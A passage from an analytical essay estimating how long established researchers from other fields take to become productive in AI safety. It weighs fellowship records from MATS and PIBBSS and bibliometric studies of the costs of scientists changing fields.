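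Mentors are harder to find. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety for MATS. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The main complaint at technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even organisations with plenty of money may be unable to take on anyone who needs much help. They look for people who can set their own direction and contribute right away. Because a hiring mistake uses up supervision they cannot replace, they rely on the judgement of people they trust who have worked with the candidate. They give ordinary academic references little weight because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

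MATS sorts researchers into three types, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Connectors define new research agendas and often found organisations. Iterators develop existing agendas through experiments and analysis, and Amplifiers help research teams grow, for instance by managing people. In interviews MATS published in 2024 as *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, many managers said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. By late 2025 technical teams still strongly preferred Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. Most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

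Recruit A, the engineer in the earlier example, suits Iterator jobs far better than recruit B, the philosopher. B looks more like a possible Connector, but managers wanted very few Connectors in 2024, and a Connector who founds an organisation needs the field's trust as well as a good idea.

The supply of junior researchers is already large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of documents on hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. It estimates from its author's unpublished data that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though MATS made offers to 5.7% of its summer applicants. If all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows took Iterator jobs, 400 to 500 new Amplifiers would be needed to manage them at the 2024 ratio. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people worked on technical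 research into existential risks from AI in 2022.

Like the interviews, the review reports that the field is short of senior researchers, but this is weak confirmation because the review relies heavily on MATS for its information and its author had been in the field for only four months.

### Mentors used and mentors gained

When mentors are scarce, the case against a slow entrant is stronger than the earlier formula implies. Suppose a mentor supervises one person at a time, and only until that person's ramp-up ends. With a mean horizon of three years, B would occupy the mentor for 1.9 years on average and produce 1.66 units of research, or about 0.9 units per year of mentoring. A would occupy the mentor for less than six months and produce 2.54 units, or 5.5 per year of mentoring, making A about six times as good a use of the mentor. To match A, B would have to need about a sixth as much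 of the mentor's time each week. An experienced scholar may well need less help than a graduate student with organising work or writing it up, but a sixth is optimistic for someone who is also learning to code.

Sometimes, though, a slow entrant takes nobody's place. The 2026 review notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a mentor would otherwise have no fellow, teaching the philosopher takes up the mentor's research time but displaces no engineer. She would still have to be admitted, and a programme that leaves places empty is presumably strict about whom it accepts. According to the interviews, some larger organisations also had room to supervise more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits, so training more mentors would not help there either.

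The best argument for recruiting experienced academics is that they might become mentors. A professor has supervised theses, judged half-finished work and told people that their favourite idea is not working. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find and that a good one need not be a great researcher. A senior scholar who would take years to become a decent experimenter may become useful much faster by managing research. The review favours new training programmes if they aim at more senior people, while most existing ones produce juniors.

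In the example, training one engineer like A each year would be worth more than B's own research if that engineer would otherwise have found no mentor. The low acceptance rates suggest that suitable candidates exist.

Much of B's seniority may not carry over. Organisations lack supervisors who can tell a junior which experiment to run next, and a career in ethics or macroeconomics does not teach that. Engineers gain seniority too, perhaps sooner. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in a small, fast-growing field a person can become one of the most experienced extremely fast. A could be supervising others before B has finished her ramp-up. B's advantage would then have to come from supervisory work that does not depend on the subject, such as managing people and keeping projects on course. An organisation could give her that work early and leave the technical advice to someone else.

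Programmes also cannot easily reserve their mentors for the fastest learners, because they cannot identify them in advance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave. In three cohorts, everything MATS knew at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. These percentages are rough because each cohort supplied fewer than 70 people. MATS also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had essentially no relation to how well fellows performed afterwards. This suggests that programmes have turned away some good researchers for mediocre coding scores. However, MATS could test this only on people it had admitted, so the finding does not show that someone who cannot code would do equally well.

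Organisations could instead try people out, but those that MATS interviewed disagree about how long this takes. Some want four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Others find that even three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Four weeks would suit A. But Nanda allows a month for learning the basics, so a four-week trial in experimental work would mostly measure what the philosopher knew before she arrived.

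## How long moves into alignment have taken

The best evidence of how long entrants need comes from the records of several fellowships that have given newcomers three months or more. These records are easy to misread because people use "transition time" for at least four intervals: the time until an entrant starts a first project, produces a first result that others use, gets a paid post, or can do research without much help. The order of these steps can vary. The philosopher could start a project in her first week if a mentor gives her one, and an organisation could hire her before she has found anything useful.

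Her ramp-up probably ends after her first useful output and before she can work independently, but no programme records the date.

### A fellowship for outsiders

The nearest thing to a test is the PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. For about three months, it pairs researchers from fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour with mentors who work on alignment. Most fellows have a PhD or are close to finishing one.

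The first round, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows. By PIBBSS's approximate count, they included five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The list includes no computer scientists. The programme offered a six-week reading group on AI risk, followed by twelve weeks of research with 14 mentors.

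The programme supplied the fellows' first projects, so the time they took to start one means little here. The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, but that too little of it was written up for others to read by the end of the summer. They suspected that this was partly due to academic habits, because some fellows aimed for a paper when a forum post would have let others discuss the idea sooner. When a reader asked why the review had no links to the research, the organisers replied that much of it was still unpublished. Some pairs were continuing their projects, and some projects had mainly aimed to inform the mentor's own research. Probably fewer than half of the fellows, therefore, produced something in the twelve weeks that others in the field could build on.

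Results also depended on the kind of project. About half of the projects on conceptual foundations, such as what makes something an agent, gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply ideas from biology or cognitive science to modern machine learning had more trouble, and those that did well tended to be run by fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers tried to teach the missing concepts but concluded that they had not done enough. This suggests that if the philosopher's project requires fluency in machine learning, a summer with a good mentor will not make up for the lack of it.

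Research training seemed to help. Fellows with little research experience had a harder time, and the organisers became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience or its equivalent.

The mentors' answers come closest to measuring ramp-up, because a mentor can compare what an entrant produces with the hours it takes to help. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and six thought it was better. Even if the four mentors who didn't answer all regretted taking part, 57% would still be satisfied. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that for years outsiders' work is worth less than the help they need. But the mentors also counted new contacts and fresh perspectives, and a fifth outsider may bring fewer of these than the first. Their answers also leave out the organisers' time, which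 for the 2023 round of 18 fellows was equivalent to about one and a half full-time jobs.

*Retrospective*, by Nora and Dusan, describes that second round, which they organised. The typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc, with about three years more research experience than the average fellow in 2022. Fellows had to submit three progress reports and present their work at a public symposium. The organisers were considerably more excited about the research than the year before, but they had changed both the fellows and the programme, so it is unclear which change explains the difference.

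One fellow, Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, published a proposal to use liability law, including punitive damages, to make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. Another project produced theorems about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions, and the mentor reported learning from them. A few fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. At least one fellow submitted no written work.

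Nora and Dusan say that fellows later taught university courses on AI safety, published relevant work, joined safety organisations or entered other programmes, including another fellowship. They do not report how many did each, or how long it took. Anyone who went straight into a second fellowship had clearly not completed the transition in three months.

The 2024 round had 12 fellows, one of them part-time and another a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least seven out of ten. MATS found that its own mentors' average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of four cohorts, so a seven could mean only that a project went about as well as usual, though the two groups of mentors rated different things. Doing about as well as usual would still be a good result for people new to the field.

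Matthew Clarke's move is probably the most useful single case from 2024, because he came from biomedical research and did experimental work. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret. He found that a small number of combinations of features occur far more often than the rest, so the simple picture of features as independent is wrong. He posted the result online, and a paper was in preparation when PIBBSS wrote its review. One mentor in that round described a fellow's interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is high praise for a newcomer but far from a breakthrough.

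Clarke's case shows that someone from another science can get an interpretability result within three months of starting a fellowship. PIBBSS does not report how much programming or machine learning he already knew, so his case doesn't establish that a biomedical researcher can learn interpretability that quickly. Three months is best read as the minimum length of his transition.

Evidence from later rounds is thinner. By mid-2026, PIBBSS had run another summer round in London and was recruiting for its first winter round, in Cape Town. It counted more than 73 alumni and named Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, Google, Oxford and Harvard among the places where they had found positions. Readers can't work out a success rate from this list without knowing how many alumni went to each place and when.

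### What MATS's larger numbers measure

MATS has far more alumni than PIBBSS, but they are a less useful comparison for the philosopher. Its data group engineers, students and career researchers together, and its published analyses do not show how many fellows came from outside computing. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' highest degrees but not their subjects, so it counts a doctorate in philosophy the same as one in machine learning.

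The most detailed follow-up covers 36 fellows who joined a four-month extension after a ten-week main programme. The extension ended in July 2024, and only 18 of the fellows answered the follow-up. MATS reports that 61% of those who answered, or 11 people, were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the extension's end, roughly 11 months after starting the main programme. Across all 36 fellows, the share would be 31% if none of the 18 who didn't answer were working full-time on safety, and 81% if all of them were.

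Most of those 11 people were not in jobs. A third of respondents were doing independent research (research without an employer), 22% were pursuing a PhD and 6% were at technical safety organisations, which together make up the 61%. Elsewhere the same review puts the share at established organisations at about 17%, so the number working at one could be one or three. Three respondents were unemployed. Some of the independent researchers may have been excellent at working alone, while others were looking for a permanent position in the meantime, as the review says of several alumni.

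The extension is more informative about output. Fellows said they had only begun to build momentum when the main programme ended, and many said they didn't produce anything they could show until the extension. About three-quarters published their research as a paper, a blog post or code. These fellows seem to have needed more than ten weeks, and often about half a year, to produce a first visible result, even though many arrived with relevant experience.

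Publication records for later cohorts show a similar pattern with bigger numbers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts fellows with at least one publication after the programme. It estimates that the ninth cohort had had about six months to publish and the sixth about two years. The table combines fellows who left after the main programme with those who stayed for an extension, and estimates the times for the seventh and eighth cohorts by assuming that the cohorts were evenly spaced.

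| Cohort | Approximate time to publish | Fellows tracked | Published at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 6 months | 87 | 12 (14%) |
| Eighth | 1 year | 96 | 57 (59%) |
| Seventh | 18 months | 73 | 56 (77%) |
| Sixth | 2 years | 75 | 57 (76%) |

If the cohorts are comparable, the typical fellow first publishes between six months and a year after the programme, and about a quarter have published nothing after two years. This is probably the best available estimate of time to a first output of any kind. The first *useful* output could come earlier, because colleagues can use a result before it is published, or never, because nobody builds on many papers. Citations are limited evidence of usefulness. Fellows in the eighth cohort who had stayed for an extension averaged 8.3 citations each, so others had at least noticed some of their work within about a year, but one popular paper could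 account for most of those citations.

A 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni looks more encouraging, but much of it is hard to use. MATS warns that answering was voluntary and that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. They make up under a third of the 446 fellows that MATS later counted for its first four years. The employment figures also conflict, with the share at AI safety organisations given as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, in MATS's summary and as 83–100% in its table. The table also lists 87% of one cohort's respondents at frontier AI companies and 100% at safety organisations. Some people could fit both descriptions, but the columns cannot be a simple breakdown of where people worked.

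Publication rates give a rough check on whether the respondents were typical. In the sixth and seventh cohorts, about 74% of respondents reported a publication, compared with 76% of all the fellows MATS tracked by the following spring. The tracked fellows had more time to publish, so the respondents may have been slightly ahead of the rest. In the fifth cohort, all ten respondents had published, but the tracker shows publications for only 33 of 51 fellows. Non-response may therefore distort the older results more than the recent ones.

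The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. These are the alumni's own opinions, and nobody can check what they would have achieved elsewhere. Still, nearly as many mentioned their CV as their skills, which suggests that some of the time it takes to get a paid post is spent becoming recognisable to employers rather than learning.

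MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The figure is good evidence that people stay in the field, but it has a similar limitation, because someone can hold a job for a year while using more of a supervisor's time than their work is worth.

A broader dataset covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. About 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did one afterwards, so most people don't spend years moving from one fellowship to the next. The published totals don't show how long the philosophers in the group took to become useful, because they omit people's fields of study, the dates of their first useful work, and the courses, jobs and private study that came before the fellowships.

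### Individual careers and the one-year claim

The most optimistic estimate comes from a March 2026 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. Someone asked whether short timelines should lead people to do research themselves instead of recruiting others. Asya Bergal, posting as abergal, replied that many newcomers, including some university students, had been doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. Bergal funds recruitment and training programmes at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

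Bergal has seen many more careers than most people in the field, so her estimate deserves some weight. She also has a stake in the answer, since her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of people working on catastrophic risks. She says "many cases" without giving a rate. If 50 out of 500 newcomers did useful work within a year, her claim would be true and recruiting could still be a poor bet. The useful work could also be in policy or operations, where people need to learn different things.

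Multiplier's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes nine career histories. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked them, and she chose people who were already doing work she considers impactful. Most entered AI safety as students, and none was an established philosopher, economist or neuroscientist who changed fields.

Marius Hobbhahn started a degree in cognitive science in 2015. In his first week at university, someone gave him a book about superintelligence. To prepare for AI safety, he added a computer science degree, followed by a master's and a PhD programme in machine learning. In 2022 he began alignment research on the side with a grant. He then paused the PhD, joined MATS for its winter 2022/23 cohort and founded Apollo Research. His transition took about a year counted from the grant, or about eight years counted from when he began preparing. Although he started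 in cognitive science, he was a machine-learning researcher by 2022, so his career is a poor example of how quickly a cognitive scientist can switch.

Ryan Kidd had more conventional training in another discipline, and was doing a PhD in physics when he became interested in AI risk around 2020. He took an introductory course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations and joined the MATS pilot. During its research phase, he sent an organiser a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and by late 2022 he was helping to lead it. He went from interest to a senior post in about two years, but the post was in running a research programme, so his case is weak evidence of how soon he could have produced alignment research of his own.

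Neel Nanda's early career shows why having a research job is a poor measure of usefulness, since he had paid research posts almost from the start but apparently did his useful work later. After finishing his undergraduate degree in 2020, he spent a year on three internships. By his own account, the first had almost no impact, the second was not particularly impactful as research, and the third was a bad fit, though he learned a lot from them. He then got a job at Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor and discovered that interpretability suited him.

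Experienced people can be ready for the work before they are hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field, mostly from areas such as technology, policy, law and operations. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and the like. One went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. These people were not mainly researchers, and many were interviewed after responding to an earlier article, which may have attracted people with complaints. But their experience helps balance the success stories. If an eight-month hiring process follows a three-month fellowship, the philosopher has used almost a year, even if she learned everything she needed during the fellowship.

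### Selection and the hidden head start

Both fellowships choose their participants, so their results describe people the selectors already expected to do well. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants and advises them to gain research experience before applying. No one tracks the people it rejects. If half of a fellowship's participants produce something useful within a year, that doesn't mean half of all interested academics would.

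The bias may be small for people just below the cut-off. MATS found that applications predict mentors' later ratings poorly, so some of the people it turned away would probably have done about as well as those it admitted. But the fellows' results are a poor guide to how someone with a much weaker application would do.

Preparation is the more serious problem, because it lengthens the transition but isn't included in the programme's dates. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, as had 86 of the 188 (46%) whom mentors shortlisted. With two cohorts a year, applying again usually adds at least six months. Persistence may also be a sign of ability, so waiting six months would not by itself improve a weak applicant's chances.

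Many fellows had already started moving into alignment in other ways before they arrived. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, which supplied fellows for the extension described above, 24% told MATS that they might otherwise have done alignment research on their own without a mentor. Only 10% of the cohort had a PhD. MATS also recommends PIBBSS to people who want to strengthen their applications, so a transition that seems to take three months at MATS could be the second half of a longer one that began at PIBBSS.

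### The range, and how to narrow it

An established researcher whom a programme like PIBBSS would admit could realistically produce a first useful output within three months to a year, provided the project draws on what they already know. The lower end is based on cases like Clarke's and Weil's. The upper end is closer to the usual experience of MATS fellows, many of whom already had some background in machine learning.

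People who find a paid post seem to take one to two years to get it, though this estimate rests on a few careers and a follow-up with 18 respondents. There is hardly any data on how long people take to learn to do independent research. Hobbhahn founded an organisation about a year after his first grant, but he already had years of machine learning experience. Someone who has never programmed could easily need two or three years before they can run experiments alone. The fellowship records neither rule this out nor show that it is typical.

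The philosopher's three-year ramp-up therefore looks too long for conceptual work but still plausible for experimental work. Even with a shorter ramp-up, she may still be a poor bet, because many fellows do not succeed. In the earlier example, with a mean horizon of three years, cutting her ramp-up from three years to one raised her value from 1.66 units to 3.22. If she had only a 50% chance of becoming productive, which is near the top of the 2022 organisers' cautious estimate of the share who made interesting progress, her expected value would fall to 1.61 units. The engineer, with a 90% chance, would be worth about 2.3.

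Short trials would reduce the cost of those failures. A programme that tries ten philosophers and keeps the best four avoids paying for three years of training for the other six. This may be the strongest case for recruiting from other fields, if mentors can recognise promise within a few months.

A good study would follow programme applicants, including those narrowly rejected, instead of only the fellows. It would record when each person began preparing, what machine learning they knew and how many hours of help they received. Every month, the investigators would ask mentors whether the project would go faster without the person they were mentoring. The month in which most mentors began to answer "no" would be a direct estimate of ramp-up time. Researchers who did not know the participants' backgrounds could judge their work after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

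A study that began in 2027 would not have two-year results until 2029, too late to be much use to anyone who accepts the shortest forecasts. A faster version could, in weeks, reconstruct the same dates for the roughly 73 people who have already been through PIBBSS and for its near-misses. If about half of the 73 had succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one. Results for single disciplines would be much less certain. Even if a quarter of the alumni were philosophers, as in 2022, there would be only about 18 of them.

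## What happens when scientists in general change fields

The fellowship records cover relatively few people, all hand-picked. Studies of scientists in general use far larger samples, often millions of papers, and can show whether people who move far from their earlier work do worse than those who stay close to it. They show much less about how long any loss lasts, and the argument about timelines depends on that.

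### Measuring a pivot

The largest of these studies treats the journals that a paper cites as a sign of the knowledge behind it. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, count how often each journal appears in the references of an author's papers from the previous three years. They make the same count for the author's new paper and compare the two lists:

pivot = 1 − (new · old) / (|new| × |old|)

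The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Its numerator is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the two counts. Its denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of them.

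Suppose the philosopher's recent papers cited the journal *Mind* four times and *Ethics* three times, and never cited a machine-learning journal. Her old list is (4, 3, 0), which has a length of 5. Three papers she might write next would score as follows.

| The new paper cites | New list | Similarity | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind* and *Ethics* | (3, 4, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.04 |
| *Mind* and a machine-learning journal | (3, 0, 4) | 12/25 = 0.48 | 0.52 |
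| Only the machine-learning journal | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 1 |

The second paper would be ordinary by this measure. Excluding work on COVID-19, the median pivot in 2020 was 0.60, because most researchers' reading changes a good deal from one paper to the next.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into 20 equal groups by the average pivot of their authors. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also ranked higher on average, at the 58th percentile of citations, compared with the 36th for those with the largest.

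In the paper's supplement, Hill and colleagues report that the average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7 when a researcher publishes in a new field, out of 22 broad ones. They estimate that an increase of that size makes a hit about 40% less likely.

Differences between researchers seem to explain only part of the pivot penalty. Weaker researchers might change direction more often, which would produce a penalty even if the move itself did no harm, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. An earlier version of their study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), reports that a researcher's smallest pivots are 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that researcher's other work, and the largest are 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points is three-quarters of the 5.2-point gap across all papers.

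An unfamiliar audience also explains some of the penalty, which is 26% smaller when the same person publishes several papers in the same journal. The rest probably has more to do with the work itself. Papers with large pivots tend to combine sources that few others cite together, as one would hope from an outsider. But they also lack the base of conventional combinations that highly cited papers usually have, because the researchers don't know enough of the new field's existing work.

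Papers with small pivots are three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to be among the most cited, at thresholds ranging from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and the gap is wider at the higher thresholds. The citation data therefore don't support the argument that outsiders are valuable for rare breakthroughs that averages hide.

The philosopher's seniority probably makes little difference. Across all papers from 2010, the penalty was slightly steeper for researchers further into their careers. Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person, among researchers with identical recent output. In that comparison the penalty was somewhat steeper for those in their first three years, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

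The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the 2024 version. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, list the evaluator's concerns that the study doesn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough, that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the result, and that it compares journals instead of fields. The supplement addresses some of these concerns. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, and it remains when the measure uses 154 fields instead of thousands of journals. The concern about benefits remains. For example, if an economist's mediocre alignment paper gives a machine-learning researcher the idea for an excellent one, the credit goes to the second paper.

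The measure also works badly in parts of computing. Ten small fields show no penalty, and the three largest are branches of computer science. Researchers there publish mainly at conferences, and databases often list each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone who has not changed direction can appear to have made a large pivot. Alignment researchers also rely on conferences, and on forum posts that such databases mostly miss, so the same method would give poor estimates for alignment.

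### Scientists whom a retraction pushed to move

Even comparisons within one career can mislead, because people may change direction when their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events outside researchers' control that pushed them to move. They identified 13,455 retracted papers and about 165,000 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. Each retraction made the line of work these researchers were building on less reliable. The study compared them with about 163,000 researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year as a retracted paper.

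After the retractions, the affected researchers' average pivot rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both changes were larger among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, and so had probably relied on it more. Their pivot rose by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

This is good evidence that the penalty isn't only due to who chooses to move, but it probably overstates the penalty's size. If the retractions did harm only by making people pivot, a pivot larger by 0.1 would lower the chance of a hit by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 in the ordinary comparison of papers by the same person. The estimates may differ partly because forced moves go worse than chosen ones, but a retraction can also ruin a researcher's half-finished projects even if they don't change direction.

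A smaller test on psychologists shows that the assumption can fail badly. In 2015, a large replication project could not reproduce 64 of the 100 psychology results it examined. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 papers then pivoted slightly more (by 0.014), and their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused the whole fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The small sample makes the estimate very uncertain, but the failed replications may well have hurt these researchers in other ways.

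A philosopher who moves to alignment by choice is better placed than the researchers in either test, because she still has her old expertise and nobody has discredited her earlier work.

### The rush to study COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest precedent for an urgent call for researchers from other fields. Before 2020, nobody had studied the disease, and few researchers worked on coronaviruses. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19, and every field had contributed some. The median pivot for COVID papers was 0.82.

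The supplement gives three examples. One author, with a pivot of 0.18, went from studying bat viruses and the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome to isolating the new virus. Another, with a pivot of 0.51, went from research on HIV and influenza to a COVID vaccine candidate. The third, with a pivot of 0.95, went from statistical work on urban crime to writing about the difficulty of forecasting the pandemic. An interpretability researcher who joins a new project on scheming is in roughly the first author's position, and the philosopher is in the third's.

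The papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each by the share of its journal's past papers that had become hits. COVID papers appeared in considerably better journals than other papers. Among COVID papers, though, those with large pivots still appeared in substantially weaker journals than those with small ones.

A funder deciding between two people who both want to work on the urgent problem should compare small and large pivots within that topic, and that comparison favours the engineer, recruit A. The philosopher, recruit B, is choosing between a large pivot into the topic and another paper in her own field. She might do better by journal impact if she stayed, since the 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in weaker journals than non-COVID papers with a pivot at or below the median. But journal rank doesn't measure how much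 the world needs the answer, and a modest contribution to an emergency can be worth more than an excellent paper that could have waited ten years.

Collaboration improved the work but did not remove the penalty for changing fields. COVID papers had about 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and the researchers who wrote them worked with new colleagues unusually often. Large teams and teams with new members tended to do better, so an outsider could gain from joining one. The same reasoning supports pairing philosophers with machine-learning engineers. Still, within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots did worse. This was also true both among papers with grants and among those without. The penalty stayed large when Hill and colleagues adjusted for team size, new co-authors, funding, career stage and past success together.

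The pattern varied by field, especially among COVID papers. Among non-COVID papers from 2020, larger pivots were associated with weaker journals in about 90% of fields. Among COVID papers, this held in only 60% of the 111 fields with at least 20 such papers. Small samples may explain much of the difference, but researchers from some fields may have faced little or no penalty for moving into COVID research.

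During the pandemic, thousands of researchers also published on a topic new to them within a year, many of them within months. This is evidence against the idea that people from other fields need years before they can contribute anything, although a published paper isn't necessarily useful. And someone who wrote a single COVID paper before returning to crime statistics had little reason to learn virology properly, whereas people who enter alignment usually intend to stay.

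### Changing field at the start of a career

Doctoral students who change subject have less to unlearn and no reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the words in each subject's abstracts.

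Applicants who made an average-sized pivot were 5.3% less likely to be admitted than similar applicants to the same programme who stayed in their subject, a difference of 0.8 percentage points against an overall admission rate of 15%. This is about the same disadvantage as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

Among students who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%. Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in publications or citations, either on average or in the chance of being in the top fifth of a cohort. Students who changed subject therefore did not do noticeably worse research, but they showed no sign of producing exceptional work that would make up for their slower progress.

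This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring lost time, and the loss looks small. If students had the same chance of graduating every month, a 10.7% lower rate would lengthen the average PhD by 12%, or about seven months in five years. The actual delay is probably shorter, since most students finish within a fairly narrow span of years. Part of the gap may also come from students who never finish, rather than from students who finish late.

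However, the average pivot in this study is modest, about the distance from physics to astronomy. Moving from psychology to neuroscience is twice as far, and would lower the graduation rate by about 21% if the effect grows with distance as the researchers' model assumes. The admissions data make that assumption doubtful, because applicants making larger pivots were at no greater disadvantage than those making smaller ones, before any adjustment for grades and similar factors.

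The figures for enrolled students also cover only people who were admitted. Xiang and colleagues think the true penalties are probably worse, because admissions committees may have turned away the applicants least likely to succeed. They do not claim that changing subject caused the slower graduation. A student with a weak attachment to any one discipline might be more likely both to switch and to leave.

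A recommendation from someone in the new field may help. Each unit of distance lowered the chance of admission by 3.5 percentage points among applicants without a recommendation, but by only 0.9 among those with one. This difference could be chance under the researchers' main measure of distance, but it was statistically significant under two alternative measures. MATS's mentors seem to respond to similar signals, since they shortlisted applicants with a referee in AI safety nearly three times as often as others. It isn't clear how much the letter itself contributes in either case, because people who can get one have usually done some work in the field already.

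### The price of moving a scientist

Funders can try to pay established scientists to change direction. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers inferred how much money scientists wanted for changing topic from which of them entered and how close each competition was to their earlier work. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to make a project 30% different from earlier work, far more than the institutes pay under any of their common grants.

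Myers's $4 million estimate is not comparable to the roughly $30,000 that MATS spends on a fellow. The $4 million is research funding for a laboratory, and it reflects what scientists would accept to change topics, not what retraining them would cost. Many had staff and equipment suited to their existing topic and little wish to leave it. People who apply to an alignment fellowship have already decided to move, and some, such as philosophers, have no laboratory to convert. Myers's estimate does suggest that recruiting eminent scientists who are content where they are would be extremely expensive.

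Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. The changes in topic faded four to five years after the award. That is a serious drawback for most fields, but it matters less for alignment the shorter one's timelines are, because a funder with timelines of four years or less has no use for a change that lasts longer.

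Myers also points out that almost no major funder pays scientists to change fields. Grants are for results, so a scientist who needs a year to learn a new subject has to find the time elsewhere. Alignment fellowships fund some of this learning, but most last only a few months.

### Whether output recovers

*Become a better you* (Yu, Szymanski and Jia, 2021) compares the topics of the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists, each of whom had published at least 16. Physicists who had moved further were more likely to have increased their citations, even after adjustment for differences between fields, and they published no more slowly than those who had stayed put. This is the nearest substitute for an ideal study, which would follow scientists for several years after a change of field and compare them with similar people who stayed.

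This apparent full recovery applies only to physicists who established themselves in a new area. Those who tried one and published too little there never entered the data, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The study counts papers rather than years, so a physicist who recovered in 18 months looks the same as one who took a decade. Every move was also within physics, where the mathematics and much of the training carry over.

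Other studies disagree about whether changing topic helps or harms a career. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, find that scientists who switch often in their first 12 years publish less overall, while those who switch often later publish more. Frequent switchers get fewer citations per paper at every career stage. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that, in biomedicine, an increase of one standard deviation in a researcher's specialisation is associated with about 25% more impact per paper. This reward shrinks over a career but never turns negative.

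*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Some studies count how often scientists switch, others measure how far they move, and few account for successful scientists being less likely to switch at all. Once Yang and colleagues allowed for past success, the apparent harm from frequent switching disappeared in their data on physicists. The group that did best moved often but only to neighbouring topics, and earned up to 19% more citations per future paper than others. That pattern suits an economist who starts with the incentives of AI systems and moves gradually towards experiments, though there may not be time for this if timelines are short.

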